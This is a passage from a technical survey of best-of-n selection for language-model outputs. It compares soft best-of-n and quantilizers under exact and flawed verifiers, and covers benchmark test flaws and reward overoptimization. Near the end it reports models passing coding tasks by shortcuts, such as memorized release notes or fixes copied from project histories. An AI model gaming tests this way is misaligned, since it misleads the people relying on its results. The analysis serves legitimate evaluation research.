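With one translation per problem, the language model judge approved fewer than the humans did. With up to 128, it approved nearly everything, but Herald's human-rated accuracy rose by only 7 points. The extra translations probably gave the system more chances to find a wrong one that the judge would accept.

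These errors affect the final score. When Kimina translated the problems and a small Goedel-Prover-V2 model wrote the proofs, Lean accepted a proof for 77.5% of the test problems. The score fell to 49.2% after Ospanov and colleagues excluded proofs of greatly simplified problems. On a version of the benchmark with corrected statements, the same two models scored 74.2% before this exclusion and 69.7% after it, so most of the original gap came from the benchmark.

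## What softer selection costs when the verifier is exact

A prover that uses Lean submits an accepted proof whenever it has one, while a softer rule would sometimes submit a rejected proof instead. Researchers designed softer rules for scores that can be wrong, but it is easy to calculate how much they would lower the success rate when the score is always right.

### Two soft rules

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines a rule that draws n attempts as usual and then picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. If attempt i has score r_i, the rule returns it with probability

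exp(r_i/λ) / [exp(r_1/λ) + … + exp(r_n/λ)]

Language models use the same formula to draw tokens, with the temperature in place of λ. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, the scores hardly matter and the result is like a single attempt by the base model. (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write λ for the inverse of this quantity, so in their paper a larger λ means harder selection.)

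The effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the rule is e^(1/λ) times as likely to return a given passing attempt as a given failing one. That factor is about 2.7 at λ = 1, 148 at λ = 0.2 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

The other rule is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It ranks the base model's possible outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities the same as in the base model. With q = 1 it samples from the whole base model, and as q approaches zero it always picks the highest-scoring output. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the case where the base distribution consists of actions a human might take, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between imitating a human and maximizing the score.

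Because a system can't rank every possible output, it can instead draw n attempts and choose at random from the best m, where m/n = q. Setting m = 1 gives best-of-n. The calculations below assume that every rule breaks ties at random.

### Accuracy with pass-or-fail scores

Suppose c of the n attempts are correct. Soft best-of-n gives each correct attempt a weight of e^(1/λ) and each wrong one a weight of 1, so its chance of returning a correct answer is

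c·e^(1/λ) / (c·e^(1/λ) + n − c)

As n grows, c/n approaches p and the accuracy approaches

p·e^(1/λ) / (p·e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives this limit for a pass-or-fail reward. However many attempts the system draws, its accuracy stays below it.

For the ideal quantilizer there are two cases. If p is at least q, the top fraction contains only correct outputs and the accuracy is 1. If p is smaller than q, the top fraction contains all the correct outputs and fills up with wrong ones, so a random draw from it is correct with probability p/q. In short:

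accuracy = min(1, p/q)

The version with n attempts is correct with probability c/m when c is less than m, and always correct otherwise.

These formulas give the following accuracies on a problem with p = 0.01:

| Attempts | Hard selection | Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.2 | Random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 42.7% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 58.5% | 10.0% |
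| 10,000 | practically 100% | 59.8% | 10.0% |

With ten attempts, soft best-of-n does almost as well as hard selection. If one attempt passes, it has a weight of 148, while the other nine have a combined weight of 9. But a thousand attempts contain about ten correct answers, with a total weight of 1,484, and 990 wrong ones, with a total weight of 990. The correct answers therefore have only about 60% of the weight, and drawing more attempts doesn't change that proportion because wrong answers accumulate along with correct ones.

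At a fixed number of samples, no soft rule can be more accurate than hard selection, because softening affects accuracy only by sometimes returning a failing attempt when a passing one was available. This holds for every possible batch of attempts, even if they aren't independent, so softness looks like a pure loss of capability here.

The size of the loss depends on p. On a problem with p = 0.5, a hundred attempts practically always include at least ten correct ones, so choosing from the top ten costs almost nothing. Soft best-of-n with λ = 0.2 reaches 99.3%. The losses are much larger on hard problems, as the invented four-group benchmark from earlier shows when each rule chooses from 10,000 attempts:

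| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 90.8% |
| Random choice from the top 100 | 100% | 96% | 10% | 1% | 51.8% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.2 | 94% | 60% | 13% | 1.4% | 42.1% |

Hard selection with only 100 attempts scores 43.5% on this benchmark, slightly more than soft best-of-n with 10,000.

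The rule that chooses from the top 100 has q = 0.01, and nearly all its losses are on problems where p is below 0.01. It loses 4 points at p = 0.01 because the number of correct attempts varies around 100 and is sometimes lower. On the hardest problems, it can raise the chance of success to at most 100 times p, while hard selection with enough attempts can raise it to nearly 1. Most of the gains from very large numbers of attempts come from the long tail of hard problems, so a fixed soft rule loses most of those gains.

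Making the rule less soft lowers the threshold but does not remove it. The limiting accuracy of soft best-of-n is 50% when p is about e^(−1/λ), which is 0.7% for λ = 0.2 and 0.005% for λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.1 and enough attempts, accuracy is 99.6% at p = 0.01 but only 69% at p = 0.0001.

### Hard selection as conditioning on correctness

The comparison so far has counted only correct answers. The usual argument for soft selection is that harder selection might increase something the score leaves out, such as a program's side effects. But with a pass-or-fail exact verifier, hard selection changes the base model's behaviour only in a limited way.

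When at least one attempt passes, the system returns one of the passing attempts at random. Each is a random draw from the base model's correct outputs, so the returned answer has the same distribution as those outputs. Drawing more attempts makes a correct answer more likely to be available but doesn't change which correct answer the system tends to return. If 2% of the base model's correct programs use an outdated library, so will 2% of the correct programs that best-of-10,000 returns.

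The concentration ratio measures how many times likelier an output becomes after selection. For hard selection, every correct output has the ratio

[1 − (1 − p)^n] / p

and every wrong output has the ratio (1 − p)^(n−1), because the system returns a wrong answer only when all n attempts fail. The numerator in the first formula is a probability, so the ratio can't exceed 1/p. It can't exceed n either, since the chance of at least one success in n attempts is at most np. The ratio for a correct answer is therefore never more than min(n, 1/p). At p = 0.01, it stops at 100 however many attempts the system draws.

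This limit depends on the score having only two values. Suppose the verifier measures running time and the system returns the fastest correct program. The system then returns the fastest program the base model can write whenever it appears among the n attempts. If that program is very rare, the system is about n times as likely to return it as the base model is to write it in a single attempt. More attempts therefore keep pushing the system towards unusually fast programs, even if every measurement is exact. Something similar happens with a pass-or-fail verifier if the system breaks ties by another score, such as program length. The answers are still correct, but they are no longer typical of the base model's correct answers.

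### KL divergence from the base model

Researchers often summarise the overall change with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Here it is the average logarithm of the concentration ratio over the outputs the system returns, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If A is the accuracy of hard selection, 1 − (1 − p)^n, then

KL = A·log(A/p) + (1 − A)·log[(1 − A)/(1 − p)]

As n grows, A approaches 1, the second term disappears, and the KL divergence approaches log(1/p). For p = 0.01, that is 4.6 nats.

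The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which keeps growing with n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but later work proved it is only an upper bound. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) says that one proof assumes a finite set of outputs that all have different scores, that another relaxes the condition on the scores, and that the bound is tight under some assumptions.

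The formula comes from the case of a continuous score without ties. Let u be an output's rank under the base model, uniformly distributed from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of n attempts has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), which is also the concentration ratio at that rank. Averaging the ratio's logarithm over best-of-n outputs gives log n − (n − 1)/n. At the top rank the ratio is n, so it grows without limit as n increases.

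With pass-or-fail scores, the actual divergence is lower. These figures are for p = 0.01:

| Attempts | Concentration ratio of a correct answer | Actual KL divergence (nats) | General bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.13 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 63 | 2.27 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.60 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.61 | 8.21 |

The general formula would overstate the divergence for best-of-10,000 on this problem by more than 75%. Nothing important changes after the first thousand attempts, because by then the system returns a correct answer almost every time.

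Soft best-of-n is designed to raise the average score as much as possible for a given KL divergence. The theoretical optimum multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Computing it requires the scores of all possible outputs, so soft best-of-n approximates it with n attempts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs, each with a different score, where hard selection with a moderate number of attempts falls well short of the optimum and the soft rule comes close.

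When the verifier returns only pass or fail, this advantage disappears. Like hard selection, both soft rules draw correct answers at random from the base model's correct outputs and wrong answers at random from its wrong ones. Two rules with the same accuracy on a problem therefore have the same output distribution and the same KL divergence. At p = 0.01, soft best-of-n with λ = 0.2 approaches 60% accuracy after thousands of attempts. Hard selection reaches the same accuracy with 91 attempts and behaves practically the same.

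So on a problem with a known p, choosing a smaller n has the same effect as choosing a softer rule and takes less compute. The rules give different results when the same settings have to work for problems with different values of p.

### What a cap on concentration protects

A quantilizer limits the concentration ratio on every problem. It never makes an output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, as Carey (2019) states in a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

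Choosing at random from the best m of n attempts has the same property. An output with base probability P appears nP times on average in n attempts, and the system returns each copy with probability at most 1/m, so it returns that output with probability at most nP/m, or P/q. Similarly, soft best-of-n multiplies an output's base probability by at most e^(1/λ) when the scores lie between 0 and 1.

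The cap limits harm that the score doesn't measure. Suppose each output does some unmeasured amount of harm, zero or more. The expected harm is the sum of each output's probability times its harm. If no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, neither does the sum. MIRI gives the examples of q = 0.1, where the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and q = 0.01, where it is at most 100 times. This limit holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful.

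The bound still matters when the verifier is exact, because a task's definition of success can leave out things people care about. MIRI quotes Taylor's example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it accidentally causes a crash. A program could measure the profit perfectly without detecting the crash.

The following figures compare hard selection with a random choice from the top 100, again using 10,000 attempts. They come from the formulas above, not from an experiment:

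| Problem | Rule | Accuracy | Concentration ratio of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | Top 100 | 96% | 96 |
| p = 0.01 | Hard selection | practically 100% | 100 |
| p = 0.0001 | Top 100 | 1% | 100 |
| p = 0.0001 | Hard selection | 63% | about 6,300 |

On the easier problem, the cap adds almost no protection because hard selection already stays within it. On the harder one, it reduces both the concentration ratio and the accuracy by a factor of about 63. The two must fall by the same factor because the ratio for a correct answer is the accuracy divided by p.

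How much harm the cap prevents depends on where the hidden costs are. Suppose that p is 0.0001 and that one in 100,000 of the base model's programs has a dangerous side effect that the verifier ignores. The chance of returning a dangerous program is then:

| Where the dangerous programs are | Base model | Top 100 of 10,000 | Hard selection from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all programs | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
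| Only among wrong programs | 0.001% | 0.00099% | 0.0004% |
| Only among correct programs | 0.001% | 0.1% | 6.3% |

If correct and wrong programs are equally likely to be dangerous, selection doesn't affect the danger. If only wrong programs are dangerous, hard selection is the safest rule. The cap helps when correct programs are more likely to be dangerous than wrong ones. In the last row, a tenth of the correct programs are dangerous, which could happen if the task sets a speed target that programs often reach by switching off a safety check.

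Even in that case, hard selection doesn't make correct answers more dangerous, since one in ten is dangerous under all three rules. The softer rule causes less harm only because it returns fewer correct answers, and 99% of the time it returns a program that the verifier has already rejected. A system could get the same protection by returning nothing in those cases, without giving the user a program known to be wrong.

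### When a quantilizer is the best choice

Softer selection is a pure loss for a fixed number of attempts, but it can improve accuracy for a fixed maximum concentration ratio. On a problem with p = 0.01, ordinary best-of-100 has a cap of 100 and gets 63.4%. Choosing from the top 100 of 10,000 attempts gets 96% with the same cap, and therefore the same limit on hidden harm, but needs a hundred times as many attempts. Hard selection from 10,000 attempts would do better still on this problem, but it would exceed the cap on harder ones.

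This is a case of a more general theorem of Taylor's, which Carey restates. A rule that makes some output t times more likely is vulnerable because all the hidden harm might come from that output. To limit the worst case, the rule has to limit t for every output. Within that limit, the rule raises the score most by giving the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows and the rest none, as a quantilizer does.

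For pass-or-fail scores, it is possible to work out whether selecting at all is worth the risk in the worst case. Let a correct answer be worth 1, and let k be the base model's average hidden cost per answer. If a rule makes correct answers t times likelier, its accuracy is pt, and its hidden cost is at most kt. Its guaranteed net value is therefore

t × (p − k)

If p is greater than k, this grows with t, so the best choice is hard selection with as many attempts as possible. If p is smaller than k, any selection makes the guarantee worse, so the system should use the base model unchanged. An intermediate amount of selection is never best on a single problem where p and k are known.

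Suppose p is 0.0001. If k is 0.00001, the guaranteed value is 0.57 with hard selection from 10,000 attempts but only 0.009 with a cap of 100, so the cap loses most of the benefit. If k is 0.001, the guaranteed value is −5.7 with hard selection and −0.09 with the cap. The cap avoids most of that loss, but the base model does better than both, at −0.0009.

In practice, k is unknown, because anyone who could measure it would normally include it in the score. The same rule also has to handle many problems with different values of p. A cap is therefore a reasonable compromise, since it loses little on the easier problems and limits the damage on the rest. Intermediate settings are more useful with graded scores, where mild selection may bring most of the improvement.

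The guarantee is relative to the base model, so it is of little use if a hundred times the base model's expected harm would be a disaster. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason for concern is that caps multiply. If a system makes ten choices in a row, each with a cap of 100, a particular sequence could become up to 100^10 times as likely.

Carey points out that the guarantee also requires a limit on hidden benefits. A base model's outputs could do little net hidden harm on average because the great benefits of some offset the great harms of others. A quantilizer that kept the harmful outputs and dropped the beneficial ones could then do far more harm than the average suggests. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. If only the benefits are unlimited, the best guarantee comes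 from either the base distribution or full optimization, depending on the numbers.

### The lack of direct experiments

No published experiment seems to have run soft best-of-n or a quantilizer on a language model's attempts with true correctness as the score. The developers of soft best-of-n left its use on real models to future work. In *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, Kobayashi (2026) extends the method partly because a suitable temperature depends so heavily on the scale of the scores. But he tests the extension on simulated movement tasks, scoring how much an agent's actions influence what happens next.

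*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems with definite right answers, but always selects the attempt that a reward model scores highest. Its theory also assumes that scores vary continuously, which rules out a verifier that returns only pass or fail. Aminian et al. and Khalaf et al. study soft selection rules mainly as a remedy for imperfect scores. Khalaf et al. also say that the true reward would rise steadily if a system could select on it directly, which agrees with the calculations here.

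Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, but with scores designed to differ from the real goal. The quantilizers did better on the real goal than agents trained to maximize the score, though only one, in one environment, clearly beat simple imitation of the demonstrations. The theory gives no guarantee in that environment, so the result provides little evidence about the bound.

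Accuracy can be calculated from existing records of attempts, so the lack of experiments matters less here than it would for most questions. In the GSM8K attempts by Llama-3-70B-Instruct described earlier, only one of the 127 problems was hard, with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts. Hard selection from those attempts solves every problem. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 100 solves the 126 easier problems every time and the hard one 13% of the time, for an average of 99.3%. Soft best-of-n with λ = 0.2 solves the hard problem 16% of the time and each of the others at least 97% of the time. The quantilizer loses less than a percentage point because only one problem has p below q.

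A record of passes and failures contains no information about hidden harm. Measuring how much protection the cap provides would require inspecting the passing programs for side effects that the tests don't check for, and comparing how often those effects occur in passing and failing attempts.

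## What happens when the tests accept wrong answers

The argument against soft selection in the last section relies on every passing attempt being correct. Real test suites sometimes accept wrong programs, so best-of-n sometimes returns one of these false positives. How much this matters depends on the tests' false-positive rate and on how rare correct programs are.

### Wrong programs that pass

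While building CodeContests, Li and colleagues checked by hand how often tests accepted wrong programs. For each benchmark, including APPS, an older collection of programming problems, they picked 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model appeared to have solved and read one passing program per problem.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Attempts per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
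| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

To improve on the original tests, Li and colleagues made random changes to existing inputs, such as adding to a number or swapping characters in a string. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. They also removed problems that still had too few tests.

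The remaining 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could be above 10%. Another 42% of the programs gave the right outputs but ran too slowly. The final test suite is close to an exact verifier if programs only have to compute the right output, but not if they also have to meet the time limit.

The HumanEval figure suggests that some results in earlier sections may be too high. Codex solved 77.5% of HumanEval when the unit tests were used to pick the best of 100 attempts. If 30% of those solutions were wrong, the real figure would be about 54%. This estimate is rough because the 30% comes from a different model.

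### Correct programs that fail

Test suites also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on human solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had listed solutions that failed. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. In others, correct programs fail because the extra tests that removed most of the false positives include inputs changed in ways that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number.

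On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can give different verdicts on the same repair. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a repair that doesn't sort the items passes only when they happen to come out in the expected order. Repeated sampling makes such a lucky pass more likely. If a repair like this passes one run in twenty, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 similar repairs will pass. Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing the problems with flaky tests, so flaky tests don't explain the gains they reported.

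OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4%. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the audited problems. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a valid repair that uses another name fails. The tests checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%. The rate of flaws is probably lower on problems that o3 solved easily, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the 500-problem benchmark.

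OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a different audit of the whole set, which estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

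The automated review identified tests that let incomplete repairs pass as the main flaw in only 4.1% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while the engineers did so in 9.4%. The SWE-bench Verified audit provides little evidence about this kind of error because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, and a test that accepts wrong repairs makes a problem look solved.

### Lucky guesses on math problems

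An answer key can also accept faulty reasoning. A random guess on an AIME problem is right one time in a thousand, so 1,000 guesses have a 63% chance of including at least one that matches the key. With 10,000 guesses, the chance is over 99.99%.

Language models don't guess uniformly. A model that tends to guess small numbers, or a number from the question, will give some answers much more often than one time in a thousand and others almost never.

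On easier problems, luck seems to matter much less. Over 90% of the GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues checked were sound. Even on problems the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 of 12 were sound, excluding the problem with the wrong answer key.

Both results make sense if lucky matches matter only when sound solutions are very rare. Suppose a faulty attempt has a one in a thousand chance of matching the answer key. If 5% of the model's attempts are sound, 98% of the matching solutions will be sound. If only one attempt in 10,000 is sound, only 9% will be.

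### The ceiling on accuracy

The same calculation applies to any pass-or-fail test. Suppose a test accepts every correct attempt and a share f of the wrong ones. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct is therefore

p / [p + (1 − p)f]

If p and f are both 0.01, this is about 50%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula because extra attempts don't change the expected ratio of correct to wrong programs among those accepted.

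Iyengar gives the success rate for any number of attempts when the system picks at random among those that pass. With s = p + (1 − p)f as the chance that one attempt passes, it is

(p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes. It approaches 1 as n grows, which leaves p/s as the ceiling.

The invented four-group benchmark from earlier shows how much this can cost. The columns for individual groups are for 10,000 attempts:

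| Wrong attempts accepted | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Whole benchmark, 100 attempts | Whole benchmark, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 42.5% | 62.3% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 35.5% | 38.0% |

A test that accepts 0.1% of wrong programs does almost as well as an exact verifier with 100 attempts, but much worse with 10,000. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 adds 47 points with the exact verifier but only 2.5 with a test that accepts 1% of wrong programs. The difference comes mainly from problems where each attempt has a tiny chance p of being correct, so even a small error rate produces more false positives than correct programs.

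*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes tests that reject correct programs as less of a problem, because the system can keep sampling until one passes. This is true if no wrong programs pass, but otherwise the extra sampling also produces more false positives. If the test in the example with p = f = 0.01 also rejected half of the correct programs, the ceiling would fall from 50% to 34%.

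A benchmark that uses the same tests for selection and scoring can't reveal this ceiling, because a wrong program that passes selection also passes scoring. Measured success keeps rising with the number of attempts even if most of the newly accepted programs are wrong.

### Why softer selection doesn't help

When the only scores are pass and fail, soft selection doesn't help with a verifier that makes mistakes. It sometimes returns a rejected attempt when an accepted one is available, and if the test accepts every correct program, all the rejected ones are wrong. With p and f both 0.01 and a large number of attempts, hard selection is right 50% of the time, soft best-of-n with λ = 0.2 is right 38% of the time, and a random choice from the top tenth is right 10% of the time.

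Even if the test also rejects some correct programs, a rejected attempt is less likely to be right than an accepted one, as long as the test accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones. Returning rejected attempts some of the time therefore still lowers accuracy. Soft selection can help only if the attempts with the highest scores are less likely to be right than those scoring just below them, which requires a graded score.

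A better test would raise the ceiling. In the same example, reducing f from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 50% to 91%.

The system could also return nothing when an accepted program is too likely to be wrong. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and returning nothing is worth 0. Each attempt has an expected value of p − c(1 − p)f, so the problem is worth attempting only if

p/(1 − p) > c × f

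When p and f are both 0.01, the harm from a wrong program must be at most about equal to the benefit from a correct one.

### Weaker models have a lower ceiling

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They used the original tests to select programs and the larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to score them. For most models, they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

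Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For many of the weaker models, the ceiling on accuracy was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of attempts would let them match it. Brown and colleagues found that several attempts by a cheaper model could beat one attempt by a stronger model, but they assumed a perfect selector.

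Most of the gap came from problems whose tests were weak. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded them down to whole numbers passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The larger test suites can also be too strict. In another problem, a program failed because it raised an error when given an empty list, while the tests required it to return an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems don't specify how to handle such cases, so some of the programs they count as false positives may be reasonable answers.

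The formula for the ceiling partly explains why weaker models do worse. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that if the tests accept the same share of wrong attempts, a lower p means that a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. But the share of wrong attempts accepted differs between models. Using the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released, Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are probably almost right and fail only on unusual inputs, while a weak model's tend to fail on all inputs.

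The stronger model can still have the higher ceiling because it writes so few wrong programs. Suppose the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 87%. With those acceptance rates, 12% of the weaker model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 4% of the stronger model's. Iyengar describes the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which rises.

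The ceiling also affects training on solutions that pass a test. If p and f are both 0.01, about half of those solutions would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that this limits how much a weak model can gain from such data, though they didn't test it.

### Why extra attempts can do harm

Extra attempts can't lower accuracy in the formulas above, but they do increase the number of wrong programs the system returns. Stroebl and colleagues show how this can outweigh the benefit, using a simple model based on results for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the system stops at the first program that passes. These numbers imply the following results, as shares of all problems:

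| Attempt | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

After two attempts, the system has an accepted program for nearly all the easy problems. Later attempts are almost entirely on hard problems, where most accepted programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worthwhile but the third isn't. If a wrong program does twice that much harm, the system should stop after one attempt, and if it does ten times as much, the system shouldn't attempt the problems at all.

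This happens only because the benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. On a single problem, every attempt has the same chance of producing a correct program or a false positive, so if the first attempt is worth making, so is the hundredth. In this model, hard problems are worth attempting only if the harm from a wrong program is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one. Above that ratio, a system that could identify hard problems in advance would skip them and attempt only the easy ones. Limiting the number of attempts does this crudely, because a problem with two rejected attempts has a 97% chance of being hard.

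Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts from real programs, using 200 per HumanEval problem. When they set the harm from a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show. When they set the harm lower, the best number was much higher for Code Llama and for Cohere's Command models, and they couldn't find an intuitive reason for this. They don't estimate how harmful a wrong program is in practice, so a developer would need that estimate to use these results to decide when to stop.

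### Dividing a budget when the verifier makes mistakes

The best way to divide a budget between more attempts, a stronger model and more careful checking depends on the verifier's errors. Iyengar proposes SPLIT, which starts with a small trial on problems with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts each. It uses the results to estimate how p and the verifier's error rates vary between problems, then predicts the success rate of each possible plan and chooses the best.

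On new problems, SPLIT's success rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH with a simulated verifier, mainly because small budgets didn't allow even one attempt. But on CodeContests with real tests, the same rule did about as well as SPLIT, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

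Stricter checking can also lower the success rate. For one software agent on SWE-bench Verified, submitting its only repair for each issue without checking solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting the repair only if a language model gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct solved 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt. This comparison counts only solved issues, so it leaves out the benefit of withholding wrong repairs, which could make the check worthwhile if wrong repairs do enough harm.

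Repeating a check helps only if the mistakes vary from one check to the next. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen language model with a majority vote of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the vote raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger relative increase. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judge models, so asking again usually repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges agreed less often on wrong answers, and the vote raised success by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

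The formula for the ceiling also implies that once one program has passed, drawing more and picking at random among those that pass can't improve the chance of being right. The system can therefore stop there and use the remaining attempts on unsolved problems. On CodeContests, this raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points.

Meir and colleagues recommend sending failed problems to the back of the queue, and compared this with staying on each problem until an attempt passes. When the verifier sometimes accepted wrong answers, the advantage of requeueing shrank at intermediate budgets. False positives help the method that stays on each problem because they end work on hard problems early, which frees attempts for easier ones.

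### What passing the tests doesn't measure

To measure readability, Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow a naming convention, keep lines short or comment every line. For every model and every instruction, programs that passed the original HumanEval tests but failed the larger suite complied less often than correct programs did. Better tests should therefore improve the readability of accepted programs as well as their correctness, at least by these simple measures. They wouldn't help the system choose the more readable of two correct programs, since both would pass.

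Security is harder to test because ordinary tests use the inputs a programmer expects, while an attacker looks for unexpected ones. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a bug in security-sensitive software might be an exploitable vulnerability. In that case, a false positive could do far more harm than a correct program does good, and the best number of attempts could be very low.

A system may also pass the tests without doing the intended work. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter missing from its description, and the model's written reasoning mentioned release notes it had apparently seen in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after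 finding that some models had copied existing fixes from the projects' histories.

Selection makes such shortcuts more common in the final answers. If one attempt in 1,000 passes by a shortcut and one in 10,000 is a genuine solution, about ten of every eleven accepted programs will be shortcuts, however many attempts the system makes.

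## Learned rewards: where harder selection lowers accuracy

A learned reward is a graded score from a trained model, so a single wrong attempt may outscore every correct one, and drawing more attempts makes such an outlier more likely. A pass-or-fail test can also accept a wrong program, but it can't rank that program above a correct one that passes.

### Coverage rises while selection stalls

Brown and colleagues tested how much of their coverage a system could turn into correct final answers without an answer key. They used voting or a reward model to select among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at MATH problems. Going from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best selector's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Of the 128 problems, about twenty more had a correct attempt and the selector answered about one more correctly.

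Voting stops improving because extra votes only make it clearer which answer is the most common. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Twenty attempts almost always include a correct one, but with thousands of attempts the wrong answer practically always wins the vote. The accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

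A reward model doesn't depend on which answer is most common, so it could in principle find a rare correct attempt. But accuracy can also fall, rather than just level off, as the number of candidates grows. Cobbe and colleagues saw this happen beyond 400 candidates, and researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimization.

### The best correct attempt against the best wrong one

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* describes selection by a learned reward as a contest between the highest-scoring correct attempt and the highest-scoring wrong one. Among n attempts, about np are correct, and best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the best score among them is higher than the best score among the rest. As n grows, both scores move into the upper tails of their distributions, so the result depends less on the average scores and more on the tails.

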